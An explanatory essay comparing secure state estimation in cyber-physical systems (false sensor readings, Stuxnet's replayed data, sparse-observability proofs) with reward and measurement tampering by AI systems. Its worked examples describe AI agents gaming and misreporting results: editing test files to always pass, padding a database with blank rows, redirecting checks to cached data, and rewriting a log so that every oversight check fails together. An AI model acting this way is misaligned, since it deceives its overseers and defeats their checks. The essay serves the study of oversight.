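# Where cyber-physical attack models fail as analogies for AI reward tampering

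## False sensor readings in control systems and in AI training

Secure state estimation is a branch of control engineering concerned with working out the true condition of a physical process when an adversary has falsified some of the sensor readings. In reward tampering, an AI system interferes with the process that produces the score its developers use to train or judge it, raising the score without doing the task. In both cases, somebody has to decide what really happened from measurements that an interested party may have altered. Control engineers have proved theorems about when that decision can be made correctly, which raises the question of whether AI developers could use them.

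### The control loop of a water tank

In control engineering, the plant is the process to be controlled, such as a tank that supplies a village with water. Its state is the set of variables that, together with the inputs, determine what happens next. For this tank, the water level is enough. A sensor (a float gauge) measures the level, and an actuator (an electric pump) changes it. The controller chooses the inputs. Here it could be a few lines of code that switch the pump on below 3.0 metres and off above 3.2.

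Most plants also need an estimator. Sensors are noisy, and many state variables have no sensor of their own, so a program combines the readings with a model of the plant to work out the state. For a tank the model is bookkeeping. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use essentially this equation for the storage tanks in a municipal water network:

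$$S\,\dot h = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

Here $h$ is the level, $\dot h$ its rate of change, $S$ the tank's cross-section, and the two $q$ terms are the flows in and out. If the pump delivers 30 litres a second to a tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres and the village draws 20 litres a second, the level rises by 6 centimetres a minute.

Now suppose that, in a false-data attack, an intruder gains access to the cable between the gauge and the controller when the level is 2.5 metres, and holds the reading there. No component in the loop has broken down, and the controller keeps the pump running, which is correct for a tank at 2.5 metres. If the rim is at 4 metres, the tank overflows after 25 minutes while the control room display still shows 2.5.

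An estimator could catch this particular attack. No single gauge reading looks odd, since 2.5 metres is an ordinary level. But a flow meter on the outlet shows 20 litres a second leaving, and the pump has been ordered to deliver 30, so after ten minutes the level should be 3.1 metres. The residual, which is the difference between a reading and the plant model's prediction, has grown to 60 centimetres. Detecting the frozen gauge requires a dynamic monitor, which uses the plant's equations and can relate readings taken at different times. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish dynamic monitors from static ones, which ignore any such relation.

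The intruder can respond by falsifying the flow meter too, so that the village seems to draw 30 litres a second. The two false readings are then consistent with each other, with the physics and with the commands sent to the pump. Only another sensor, one the intruder can't reach, would show that the tank is filling. Detection therefore depends largely on how many sensors the adversary controls, and for a large class of plants control theorists have worked out exactly how many false sensors an estimator can tolerate.

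An early version of Stuxnet, malware written for the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, was designed to hide rising gas pressure from the plant's operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the alarm routines while it closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. The security company Symantec found the same replay in its own analysis, but neither Langner nor Symantec could establish how much damage the attack did.

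### Measured results in AI training

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When success is easy to check, as with a won game or a valid proof, the reward can be based directly on success. For messier tasks, as Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, developers use indirect measurements. They might measure whether a function passes some test cases when they want to know whether it always works, or how long people stay on a website when they want to know whether those people are satisfied. Developers often judge the finished system by the same sort of measurement.

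*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward from the observed reward. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the system to do the task the developers have in mind. The observed reward is the number the system actually receives, and training pushes up only that number. The observed reward can rise without the intended reward in several ways, which differ in what the system has interfered with. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, can illustrate them.

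In an example from Roger and colleagues, developers ask an agent for a function that adds two numbers, then test that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. The agent returns a function that doubles its first argument, which passes both tests but is wrong whenever the two numbers differ. There are too few tests to catch the error, but nobody has tampered with them. This is specification gaming, in which a system does something bad that earns a high reward under the objective as its developers wrote it.

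Suppose instead that the agent opens the test file and replaces every check with one that always passes. More or better tests would not have helped, because the agent has changed the program that computes the reward. This is reward tampering, which Everitt and colleagues define as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) likewise distinguishes exploiting existing flaws from altering the scoring methods or the assessment environment. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents disabled assertions and falsified metrics, and current agents often cheated in the *CheatBench* (2026) tests.

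A careful developer will use several separate checks rather than rely on one test file. Suppose an agent has to move a customer database to a new server, and the developer checks the outcome with a test suite, a script on another machine that counts the records, and a sample of look-ups through the public website. The agent loses half the records. It then pads the table with blank rows until the count is right, rewrites the tests, and points the website at a cached copy of the old data. All three checks pass, although half the records are missing. This is measurement tampering, in which a system makes the measurements of an outcome show a success that did not occur.

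Roger and colleagues built a small version of this for one of their datasets. A short program removes a diamond from a vault monitored by three checks, one for shine, one for hardness and one for the vault's text description. A rock as hard as a diamond passes the hardness check, and the program has overwritten the code behind the other two. Using several checks is meant to force an attacker to defeat each one separately, and Roger and colleagues' definition requires measurements robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance. Several checks also make an incomplete attempt visible. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage conflicts, much as the gauge contradicted the flow meter after the first intruder's attack on the water tank.

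The boundaries between these terms are less clear than the examples suggest. Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds, according to whether the system interferes with the implemented reward function (as with the edited test file) or with the information that function receives. Their example of the second kind is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Measurement tampering is also of the second kind. But they also describe interference with this information as a kind of gaming, after saying that reward tampering excludes gaming. Roger and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity. Faking the appearance of a diamond in the vault is specification gaming if the written objective was to reward that appearance, but reward tampering if it was to reward the diamond actually being there.

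Classing measurement tampering as reward tampering makes for a better comparison with control engineering, because it keeps the fact of interest (the diamond, the water level) separate from the readings. If the objective is only to get good readings, there is no separate fact for an estimator to recover.

The papers also disagree somewhat about intent. *AI Deception* describes deliberate alteration, and Roger and colleagues describe purposeful tampering. Everitt and colleagues use a weaker notion, in which a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the observed reward. They leave open whether the system must understand what it is doing. The overseer, meaning the people or programs that judge from the measurements whether the AI system achieved the intended outcome, gets the same false readings whether a plan or an accident of training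 produced them. The weaker notion is therefore enough to create the problem for the overseer.

### The correspondence, and where it strains

Most of the parts of a control loop have a recognisable counterpart in AI training.

| Role | Water tank | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The tank, its pipes and the water | The code, computers or part of the world that the AI system acts on |
| State | The water level | What is true there afterwards, such as whether the records still exist |
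| Controller | The program that switches the pump | The AI system |
| Actuators | The pump | The commands, edits and messages the AI system can issue |
| Sensors | The level gauge and the flow meter | Tests, logs, counting scripts, cameras |
| Estimator | The program that works out the level | The overseer |
| Attacker (the row that strains) | An intruder on the cable | The AI system again, so attacker and controller are the same party |

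The strain in the last row shows up in the equations. Slightly simplified, and with the controller's inputs written back in, the general model of Pasqualetti and colleagues is

$$\dot x = A x + B u + a_x, \qquad y = C x + a_y .$$

The state is $x$, the controller's inputs are $u$, and the readings are $y$. The fixed matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the plant and its sensors. The attacker adds $a_x$, which disturbs the process, and $a_y$, which corrupts the readings. Both are zero without an attack. For the tank, $x$ is the level and $a_y$ is the widening gap between the true level and the 2.5 metres on the display.

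Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker that always knows the plant's structure and full state and has unlimited computing power. But they model its interference as exogenous, meaning a signal that enters the control loop from outside. They leave out the known input $u$, and explain in a footnote that known inputs to a linear system don't affect whether a monitor can detect an attack, because the monitor can calculate their effect on the plant and subtract it. Leaving out $u$ does little harm at the waterworks, where the engineers wrote the pump program and can read its commands.

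Everitt and colleagues model an AI system's observations similarly, as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The observation at time $t$ depends on the state $S_t$ and on a term $\Theta_t$ that describes how observations relate to the facts that matter for the task. Tampering means pushing $\Theta_t$ outside its intended range, which the system's own earlier actions can do. In the notation of the control model, $a_y$ now depends on $u$, because the commands that carry out the task and the commands that falsify the readings pass through the same channel. Which sensors are compromised therefore depends on what the controller has done so far, rather than on the intruder's access to the cables.

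The overseer of a coding agent often has a complete log of its commands, so $u$ is known, but the overseer may still not know what effect those commands have. Roger and colleagues start from the worry that once training has optimised a system for reward, its behaviour may become hard to decipher, and overseers may be unable to tell whether or when tampering took place. Overseers cannot subtract an action's effect if nobody can work out what that effect is.

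Stuxnet is closer to this situation than the water tank is. According to Langner, the attack code ran on the industrial controller, between the plant's signals and the legitimate program, which kept running on fake inputs while its outputs had no effect. But the legitimate program was still separate from the malware, so engineers who discovered the malware could in principle erase it and recover the controller. In the AI case, the system that does the tampering is also the system that does the work, so there is no separate attack code to erase.

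The question is which guarantees of secure estimation still hold when $u$, $a_x$ and $a_y$ all come from one party, and what an overseer must assume where they do not. A guarantee may mean detecting an attack, identifying which parts of the system the attacker has reached, or recovering the true state despite the attack. The overseer of an AI system most wants recovery, though usually of only one fact, such as whether the records are still there.

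The guarantees rest on four premises: the adversary reaches only some of the sensors, the controller is honest, the plant follows a known model, and the quantity to estimate is a defined variable of that model. These premises are easy to overlook in the example of the water tank with a single false gauge because the tank satisfies them so easily. Its model is just litres in and litres out, and everyone agrees on what the water level is. With the coding agent, all four premises are open to doubt. The agent may be able to reach every check, it is itself the controller, nobody has an equation for the servers and software it acts on, and "the migration succeeded" is not a variable in any model.

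## The guarantee for a limited number of false sensors, and what it assumes

A tank with three level gauges is enough to show how the guarantee works. Let $x(t)$ be the water level in metres at hour $t$, and let $u(t)$ be the change in level that pumping and consumption cause over the next hour, so that

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).$$

The estimator knows $u(t)$. Each gauge reads the level directly and without noise, and the true level is 4.

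Suppose an intruder falsifies one of three gauges, so that the readings are 4, 4 and 7. An estimator that assumes at most one gauge is false reports 4, because a true level of 7 would require two false gauges.

With two false gauges, the readings might be 4, 7 and 7. The estimator detects an attack because the readings disagree, but it can't determine which gauges are false, because the level could be 4 with two false gauges or 7 with one. If the estimator still assumes that at most one gauge is false, it reports 7 and marks the only correct gauge as false.

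If all three gauges read 7, they look the same as three correct gauges on a tank at 7 metres. Gauges stuck at 7 would reveal the attack when the water level changed, as the single frozen gauge did, but an attacker can avoid this by adding a constant 3 metres to every true reading.

### Sparse observability

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, model a plant with $n$ state variables and $p$ sensors as

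$$x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), \qquad y(t) = C x(t) + a(t).$$

Each row of $C$ describes one sensor. For the tank, $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and $C$ is a column of three ones. The attacker adds the vector $a(t)$ to the readings. It is nonzero on at most $k$ of the $p$ sensors, where it can take any value. The estimator has an upper limit on $k$ but no information about which sensors are false.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout, though it need not tamper with all of them at every moment. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, defend this assumption by arguing that capturing a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. If the set changed at every step but stayed the same size, the attacker would have to keep giving up sensors it had already captured.

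A plant is observable if, without any attack, the readings over enough time steps determine the state. For an observable plant with $n$ state variables, $n$ steps are always enough. One step often isn't enough. For example, a position sensor on a car reveals the car's speed only through two successive positions. A plant is $k$-sparse observable if it stays observable no matter which $k$ sensors are removed.

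The central theorem is that an estimator can recover the state exactly, whatever the attacker does with the $k$ sensors it controls, if and only if the plant is $2k$-sparse observable. Any single gauge determines the level of the tank, so the tank stays observable after losing any two gauges. This makes it 2-sparse observable, so an estimator can tolerate one false gauge.

The condition depends on what the remaining sensors can determine, not just on how many there are. Suppose a car's state is its position and speed, and it has one GPS receiver and two speedometers. It has three sensors, like the tank, but without the GPS receiver its position can't be determined, because the speedometers don't measure where it started. The car therefore isn't even 1-sparse observable. An attacker can add a constant 500 metres to the GPS position, and the readings will still agree with both speedometers.

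### The proof

The estimator first subtracts the effect of the known inputs from the readings. It then stacks the results from $n$ successive steps into one long vector,

$$Y = \mathcal{O}x + E, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $x$ is the state at the start of the window, and $\mathcal{O}$ converts it into the readings the plant would give without an attack. The vector $E$ holds everything the attacker added, so it is nonzero only in entries for attacked sensors.

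Suppose two different states, $x$ and $x'$, could both explain $Y$, with attacks $E$ and $E'$ on at most $k$ sensors each. Then $\mathcal{O}x + E = \mathcal{O}x' + E'$, which rearranges to

$$\mathcal{O}(x - x') = E' - E.$$

The right-hand side can be nonzero only on sensors that belong to one attack or the other, and there are at most $2k$ of those. On every other sensor, $x$ and $x'$ produce the same readings at every step. The plant is therefore not observable from the other sensors alone, which contradicts $2k$-sparse observability. So if a plant meets this condition, only one state is consistent with the readings.

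For the converse, suppose that removing some set of $2k$ sensors would make a nonzero difference $v$ between two states undetectable. Split these sensors into two halves of $k$. In one scenario, the true state is $x$, and the attacker adds to the first half the readings that $v$ would have caused there. In the other, the true state is $x + v$, and the attacker subtracts from the second half the readings that $v$ causes there. Both scenarios give the same $Y$, so no estimator can distinguish $x$ from $x + v$. The tank readings of 7, 7 and 4 are ambiguous in the same way. They fit both a level of 4 with 3 metres added to two gauges and a level of 7 with 3 metres subtracted from one.

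If a plant doesn't meet the condition, the estimator's error can be very large, because the attacker can multiply $v$ by any number. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the theorem to learned controllers in mobile-phone networks and uses this fact to build an attack. The attacker picks a multiple large enough to put the true state outside its safe range while the readings still fit a harmless state.

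Fawzi and colleagues give an equivalent condition, which is that any two different states must produce different readings on more than $2k$ sensors. Since there are $p$ sensors, $k$ must be less than $p/2$. No estimator can guarantee recovery once half the sensors are false, even if the other half are accurate.

This form also shows what an estimator can still recover when the condition fails. Two states of the car that differ only in position give different readings only on the GPS receiver, while two that differ in speed give different readings on all three sensors, since the GPS positions drift apart over time. With one false sensor, the estimator can therefore still recover the car's speed, though not its position. An overseer who needs only one fact may likewise need a weaker condition than the theorem requires for the whole state.

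The doubling from $k$ to $2k$ doesn't depend on the plant being linear. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition of sparse observability to nonlinear plants. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (2017) finds the same rule for plants modeled as sequences of events, such as a valve opening or a machine stopping. For every pair of attacks on a list of possible ones, the test deletes all the event reports that either attack could alter and checks whether the remaining reports would be enough if there were no attack. The test uses pairs because nobody knows which attack is under way. If we knew which $k$ sensors were false, the estimator could ignore them, and $k$-sparse observability would be enough.

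### The likeness to error-correcting codes

A sender can protect the number 4 on an unreliable line by transmitting it three times. A receiver who gets 4, 4, 7 can then correct the error by taking the majority. This is a repetition code, and the three gauges do the same for the water level. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) makes the comparison exact for any plant of this kind.

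In coding theory, the Hamming distance between two messages is the number of positions in which they differ. If any two valid messages differ in at least $d$ positions, a receiver can detect up to $d-1$ errors and correct any number below $d/2$. Mishra and colleagues treat everything one sensor reports over $n$ steps as a single symbol, so each starting state corresponds to a message of $p$ symbols. If $\theta$ is the largest number for which the plant is $\theta$-sparse observable, the smallest distance between two such messages is $\theta + 1$. An estimator can detect up to $\theta$ false sensors and correct any number below $(\theta+1)/2$. For the tank, $\theta$ is 2, so the distance is 3, and an estimator can detect up to two false gauges and correct one.

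The paper's example has five sensors and $\theta = 3$, so there are two states that give the same reading on one sensor and different readings on the other four. If two of those four sensors match one state and two match the other, either pair of sensors could be the false one. The estimator then can't recover the state, even though three of the five sensors are correct.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that a code's designer chooses how much redundancy to build in, whereas an estimator has to work with the plant as it is. They then show that engineers can still change the matrix $A$ by feeding the state back into the inputs, which changes the number of false sensors that an estimator can tolerate. This requires a controller that follows the engineers' instructions.

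### What noise changes

Three correct gauges on a real tank might read 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2, so disagreement alone no longer proves an attack. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) consider the case of a single state variable. For every set of $p-k$ sensors, they run a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for noisy linear plants, which forms a weighted combination of the model's prediction and the readings. The estimator accepts a set if each sensor's residuals over a long window are consistent with the size that noise alone would produce.

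A false sensor may still be in the accepted set, but it can do little damage. Because $p-k$ is greater than $k$, the set also contains at least one correct sensor, and the small residuals at that sensor keep the estimate close to the truth.

The general result in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* is that, over a long enough window and with high probability, the average squared error is hardly worse than it would be with the least informative set of $p-k$ correct sensors. No estimator can guarantee better, because an attacker can make its $k$ sensors useless by holding their readings at zero. In a simulation with 20 state variables and five sensors, two of them false, Mishra and colleagues tested all ten sets of three sensors, and only the set of correct ones passed.

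Noise therefore weakens the guarantee from exact recovery to a bound on average error. The bound also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the future noise in the correct sensors, though the attacker may know how large the noise typically is. Pasqualetti and colleagues add that a false signal resembling ordinary noise can pass unnoticed, even in a plant that would have no undetectable attacks without noise.

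The search over sets can also be slow. With 15 sensors, five of them false, there are 3,003 sets of ten to try. For that size, Mishra and colleagues cut the search time about tenfold with a program that uses each failed set to rule out others.

### Undetectable and unidentifiable attacks

Pasqualetti and colleagues ask a different question: when can an attack leave no sign at all? Their attacker can disturb the process as well as the readings. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces, starting from some state $x_1$, are identical at all times to those of an attack-free run from some state $x_2$:

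$$y(x_1, \text{attack}, t) = y(x_2, \text{no attack}, t).$$

The false 7, 7, 7 on the tank meets this definition with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 7$.

Because the plant is linear, one run can be subtracted from the other. What remains is a run in which the attack is at work, the state is moving or at least nonzero, and every sensor reads zero. Control engineers call such motion zero dynamics. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an undetectable attack on a set $K$ of components exists exactly when there are a number $s$ (possibly complex), a nonzero pattern $v$ of the state variables and an attack pattern $g$ such that

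$$(sI - A)v = B_K g, \qquad Cv + D_K g = 0.$$

The matrices $B_K$ and $D_K$ pick out the state variables that the attacker can push and the sensors it can falsify. In discrete time, $v$ is a pattern that the attack multiplies by $s$ at every step. The left-hand equation requires the attacker to supply whatever part of the push the plant's own dynamics don't provide, and the right-hand equation requires it to cancel the pattern's entire effect on the sensor readings.

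This gives a way to count how many components an undetectable attack needs. If the attacker can choose its components freely, the smallest undetectable attack has size

$$\min_{s,\; v \neq 0} \; \|(sI-A)v\|_0 + \|Cv\|_0 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. The first term counts the state variables the attacker must push to sustain the pattern, and the second counts the sensors it must falsify to hide it.

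For the tank, $A = 1$ and any nonzero $v$ shows up on all three gauges. With $s = 1$, the first term is zero and the total is 3. This case corresponds to the constant error of 3 metres. With any other $s$, the total is 4. This case includes a covert attack in which an intruder drains the tank through a hidden valve while making all three gauges show a normal level. The minimum is therefore 3, as the example suggested. For the car, $v$ can be a pure shift in position, which persists on its own and shows up only on the GPS receiver, so the minimum is 1.

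An attack is unidentifiable if a different set of components, no larger than the real one, could have produced the same readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an unidentifiable attack on $k$ components exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most $2k$ does. As in the recovery proof, subtracting one explanation from the other leaves a combined attack on at most $2k$ components whose readings are zero. The smallest undetectable attack on the tank has three components. Since $2k$ first reaches 3 when $k = 2$, one false gauge is always identifiable, but two may not be.

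For linear plants with a limited number of attacked components, identifying the attack is as hard as recovering the state. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) notes that anyone who knows the true state can calculate the attack, and that both tasks are possible under the same conditions.

A plant's dynamics can make an attacker's job much harder, even when many sensors are exposed. In *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011) use a standard test model of a power grid with 14 nodes. An attacker who falsifies four of its measurements can fool a static monitor, which checks each moment separately. They then assume that one generator's rotor angle is measured correctly and that the attacker can't alter this measurement. Under that assumption, a dynamic monitor detects every attack on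 the readings, even if the attacker controls all the other measurements. In terms of the formula, every pattern that sustains itself in this grid shows up on that one angle.

In general, ruling out such weaknesses in a plant requires testing every set of $2k$ components. For a plant with 30 components, counting both state variables and sensors, and $k = 3$, that means 593,775 tests.

### The four premises

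None of these results assumes a limit on the attacker's intelligence. Like Pasqualetti and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of $A$, $C$ and the noise statistics. The recovery proof represents the attacker only by the vector $E$, and it covers every $E$ that is nonzero on at most $k$ sensors, however cleverly chosen. A more capable AI system would therefore not defeat the guarantee by ingenuity alone, although ingenuity might well let it reach more than $k$ sensors.

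The proof relies on bounded compromise in the step from $E' - E$ to "at most $2k$ sensors". If the attacker can reach every sensor, $E' - E$ may involve all of them, leaving none on which to compare $x$ with $x'$. The readings can't confirm the limit. In the tank with two false gauges, the readings 4, 7 and 7 are just what an estimator would expect from one false gauge. The limit has to come from other safeguards, such as locks, separate cables or authenticated readings.

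The proof assumes an honest controller in a preliminary step, when the estimator subtracts the effect of the inputs. Both explanations of $Y$ use the same record of $u(t)$, so its effect cancels. If the record is false, the subtraction leaves an error in $Y$ that did not come from a sensor attack.

Showkatbakhsh and colleagues relax this premise for attacks on actuators. Their attacker can add signals to at most $r$ inputs and $s$ sensors. The state can be recovered exactly when any $p - 2s$ sensors would determine it even if any $2r$ of the inputs were unknown. The tank meets this condition with its only pump compromised, because a gauge measures the level whatever the pump is doing. Some plants can tolerate an attacker who controls every input, but the limit on false sensors still has to hold. If the controller's own commands can falsify sensors, that limit is safe to assume only if no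 sequence of commands can falsify more than $s$ of them.

The equation $\mathcal{O}x + E = \mathcal{O}x' + E'$ has the same matrix $\mathcal{O}$ on both sides because the plant is known. If the two explanations could disagree about the plant, each would have its own matrix, and the equation would not reduce to a statement about $x - x'$. Suppose that one of the tank's gauges has slipped on its mounting and reads a metre too high, and nobody has noticed. An intruder then needs to falsify only one more gauge, to 5, and the readings 4, 5 and 5 lead the estimator to report 5. The estimator can tolerate only one false gauge, and the error in the model already accounts for one. In the power-grid work, Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that engineers know the grid's parameters, either by measuring them or by estimating them from data, which raises the question of whether the data are genuine.

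The last premise is that the state $x$ is already defined. The proof shows that only one $x$ can explain the readings, so somebody must already have listed the variables in $x$ and written a row of $C$ for each sensor. Suppose the village wants to know whether the water is safe to drink. Purity could be added to the state as a second variable, but no level gauge responds to it, so the counting formula gives a minimum of zero. Even without an attack, a contaminated tank and a clean one produce the same readings, and adding more level gauges would not change that. A chemical sensor would help, but only after somebody had decided which substances, in what amounts, make water unsafe.

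## An adversary that can reach every sensor

Suppose all three gauges at the waterworks send their readings over one network, and the intruder has gained access to it. The intruder could then falsify all three, so a limit on the number of false sensors is no longer useful. Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, argue that engineers can't justify such a limit in the common case where an attacker can get onto the network between the sensors and the controller. The other three premises can stay for now: the controller is honest, the engineers know the plant, and the water level is a defined variable.

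### What the plant model gives without the gauges

An engineer who measured the level before the attack, and who has a record of every input since then, doesn't need the gauges. The level follows from the inputs:

$$x(t) = x(0) + u(0) + u(1) + \dots + u(t-1).$$

If the level was 4 metres and the inputs have since added half a metre, it is now 4.5, and any other reading is false. The false readings of 7, 7 and 7 were undetectable only because the estimator had no record of the starting level. With a known starting level and an exact model, an estimator can detect any change to the readings, even if the attacker controls every gauge.

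Real models aren't exact. If the estimator's model predicts the hourly change in level only to within a centimetre, the predicted level could be wrong by a metre after 100 hours. Engineers install sensors partly to correct this drift, and an attacker can exploit the correction.

### Small false residuals that add up

A Kalman filter corrects its prediction by a fraction $K$ of the residual. An alarm sounds if the residuals are larger than noise would explain. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who can send any reading but wants the probability of an alarm to stay almost unchanged. For a standard detector, they prove that this is equivalent to a limit $\alpha$ on how far the attack may shift each residual. If $e$ is the error that the attack adds to the estimate and $z$ is the shift in the residual,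 then for a plant with one state variable

$$e(t+1) = A\,e(t) - K\,z(t+1), \qquad |z| \le \alpha.$$

For the tank, $A = 1$. Suppose $K$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 5 centimetres. The attacker makes every reading 5 centimetres higher than the estimator predicts, so the estimate's error grows by 2.5 centimetres an hour. After 40 hours the estimate is a metre too high, although no residual was large enough to look suspicious. The pump program, which the attacker hasn't altered, then lets the real level fall a metre too low.

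The error stays bounded if the plant damps out disturbances. If $A$ were 0.9, a tenth of the error would disappear every hour, and the error could never exceed $K\alpha/(1-A)$, or 25 centimetres. Jovanov and Pajic prove that a stealthy attacker can make the error grow without bound only if the plant has an unstable mode, meaning a pattern in the state that doesn't die away by itself. The attacker must also control every sensor that responds to this mode and be able to push the estimate in its direction. An attacker who controls all the sensors meets the sensor condition.

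*Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (Naghnaeian, Hirzallah and Voulgaris, 2015) likewise finds that attacks on the sensors alone can grow undetected only if the plant is unstable. It counts as safe a borderline plant like the tank, where disturbances neither grow nor shrink. But its argument for this case considers only false signals of limited size, and the false signal in the tank attack grows steadily.

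An AI system's mistakes are often as persistent as an error in the tank's level. A deleted record stays deleted until somebody restores it.

The secure estimators from the previous section can do even worse than a Kalman filter here. Many of them estimate the state separately from each short window of readings. Khazraei and Pajic show that if every sensor is compromised, an attacker can give such an estimator an arbitrarily large error at a single step, even if the plant is stable. They add a second alarm, which sounds if an estimate doesn't follow from the previous one under the plant's equations. With this alarm, lasting unbounded errors are again possible only for unstable plants. The plant model is still useful when all the readings are false, because it limits how quickly the attacker can move the estimate.

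### A learner whose rewards are corrupted

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask whether an agent can find out which outcomes are good if its reward readings may be false. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions that move it between states and receives a reward in each one. They then separate the true reward of a state, $\dot R(s)$, from the observed reward,

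$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The corruption function $C_s$ maps the true reward in state $s$ to the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ turns every true reward there into 1, the maximum. The robot always identifies its state correctly, and only the reward reading can be false.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true rewards from the start. In their no-free-lunch theorem, they prove that if any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

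The proof pairs every world with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror world replaces each true reward by 1 minus that reward. It also has a different corruption function, which reverses the change before doing what the original function did:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(r) = C_s(1-r).$$

The observed rewards are then identical in both worlds, so an agent behaves identically in both. Suppose it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world. It collects $t - G$ in the mirror world, because the two true rewards add up to 1 at every step. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any agent could collect in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then $t - m$, and the agent's two regrets are

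$$M - G \qquad \text{and} \qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.$$

The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M - m$ is the regret of the worst possible agent in the original world, choosing the world where this difference is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot can spend each of 100 steps either in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or baking cakes, where it reads 0. The readings may both be correct or both be reversed. A robot that always showers has a regret of 0 if they are correct and 100 if they are reversed. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 50 in either case, and no strategy has a better worst case.

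As with the false 7, 7 and 7, two different worlds produce the same readings. For the tank, a known starting level and the plant's equations could show which world is real, but they don't help the robot. Both of the robot's possible worlds have the same rules for moving between states. The robot could know those rules perfectly and still not know which world it is in, because they don't predict how good it is to be in each state.

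Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with no traps and plenty of high-reward states, in which at most two of $n$ risky states are corrupt. Even an agent that tries to maximise the true reward can have a long-run regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, or 0.9 when $n$ is 10. The agent explores, then settles on the state that seems best given its readings. But the same readings could come from a world where that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while the other corrupt state has the highest. The agent can't tell which world it is in because it observes each state's reward only from within that state. In the terms of the previous section, each reward has a single sensor, so the reward isn't even 1-sparse observable.

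Everitt and colleagues provide more sensors through decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, a supervisor might evaluate a situation that the agent isn't currently in. Any reading the agent takes in a corrupt state may be false, but the agent can compare readings taken in different states. If at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, provided that it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. A safe state might be the laboratory where engineers built the agent. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote, which gives the right answer because true readings outnumber false ones, as they did with one false water gauge among three.

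This rule is $2k$-sparse observability in the special case where every sensor measures the whole quantity of interest. Each water gauge does this, but the car's speedometers don't. Everitt and colleagues also note that a slightly weaker condition is enough, because an agent that discovers a state has given one false reading can ignore that state's other readings.

This learner is designed to find the true reward, so it visits the states it needs, compares the readings and acts on the result. An agent that maximises the observed reward would instead stay in the shower. When people oversee an AI system, they compare the readings, but the AI system decides which states it visits. If the laboratory is the only safe state and the AI system never goes back there, the overseer never gets a reliable reading. The theorem also treats corruption as a fixed property of the states, whereas an AI system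 that tampers with its measurements may create new corrupt states as it works.

### Five checks and one log file

The majority vote works only if the number of false readings is limited. Such a limit may mean very little for AI measurements, because they often depend on the same software, machines and human readers.

Suppose an agent is moving another customer database with a migration program that writes a line to a log file for each record it copies. The overseer has five checks. At first, all five depend on the log, but the overseer later changes two of them.

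| Check | What it uses at first | What it uses later |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of failed copies | Log file | Log file |
| Alarm for error messages | Log file | Log file |
| Record count | Log file | New database |
| Grade from another AI system | Log file | Log file |
| Human review | Summary of the log file | Phone calls to ten customers |

With five checks, a majority vote should tolerate two false ones. But if the agent changes the program so that it logs every record as copied, all five checks become false at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The checks all rely on one sensor, the program's log, even though the dashboard, the alarm and the human reviewer look like different kinds of evidence.

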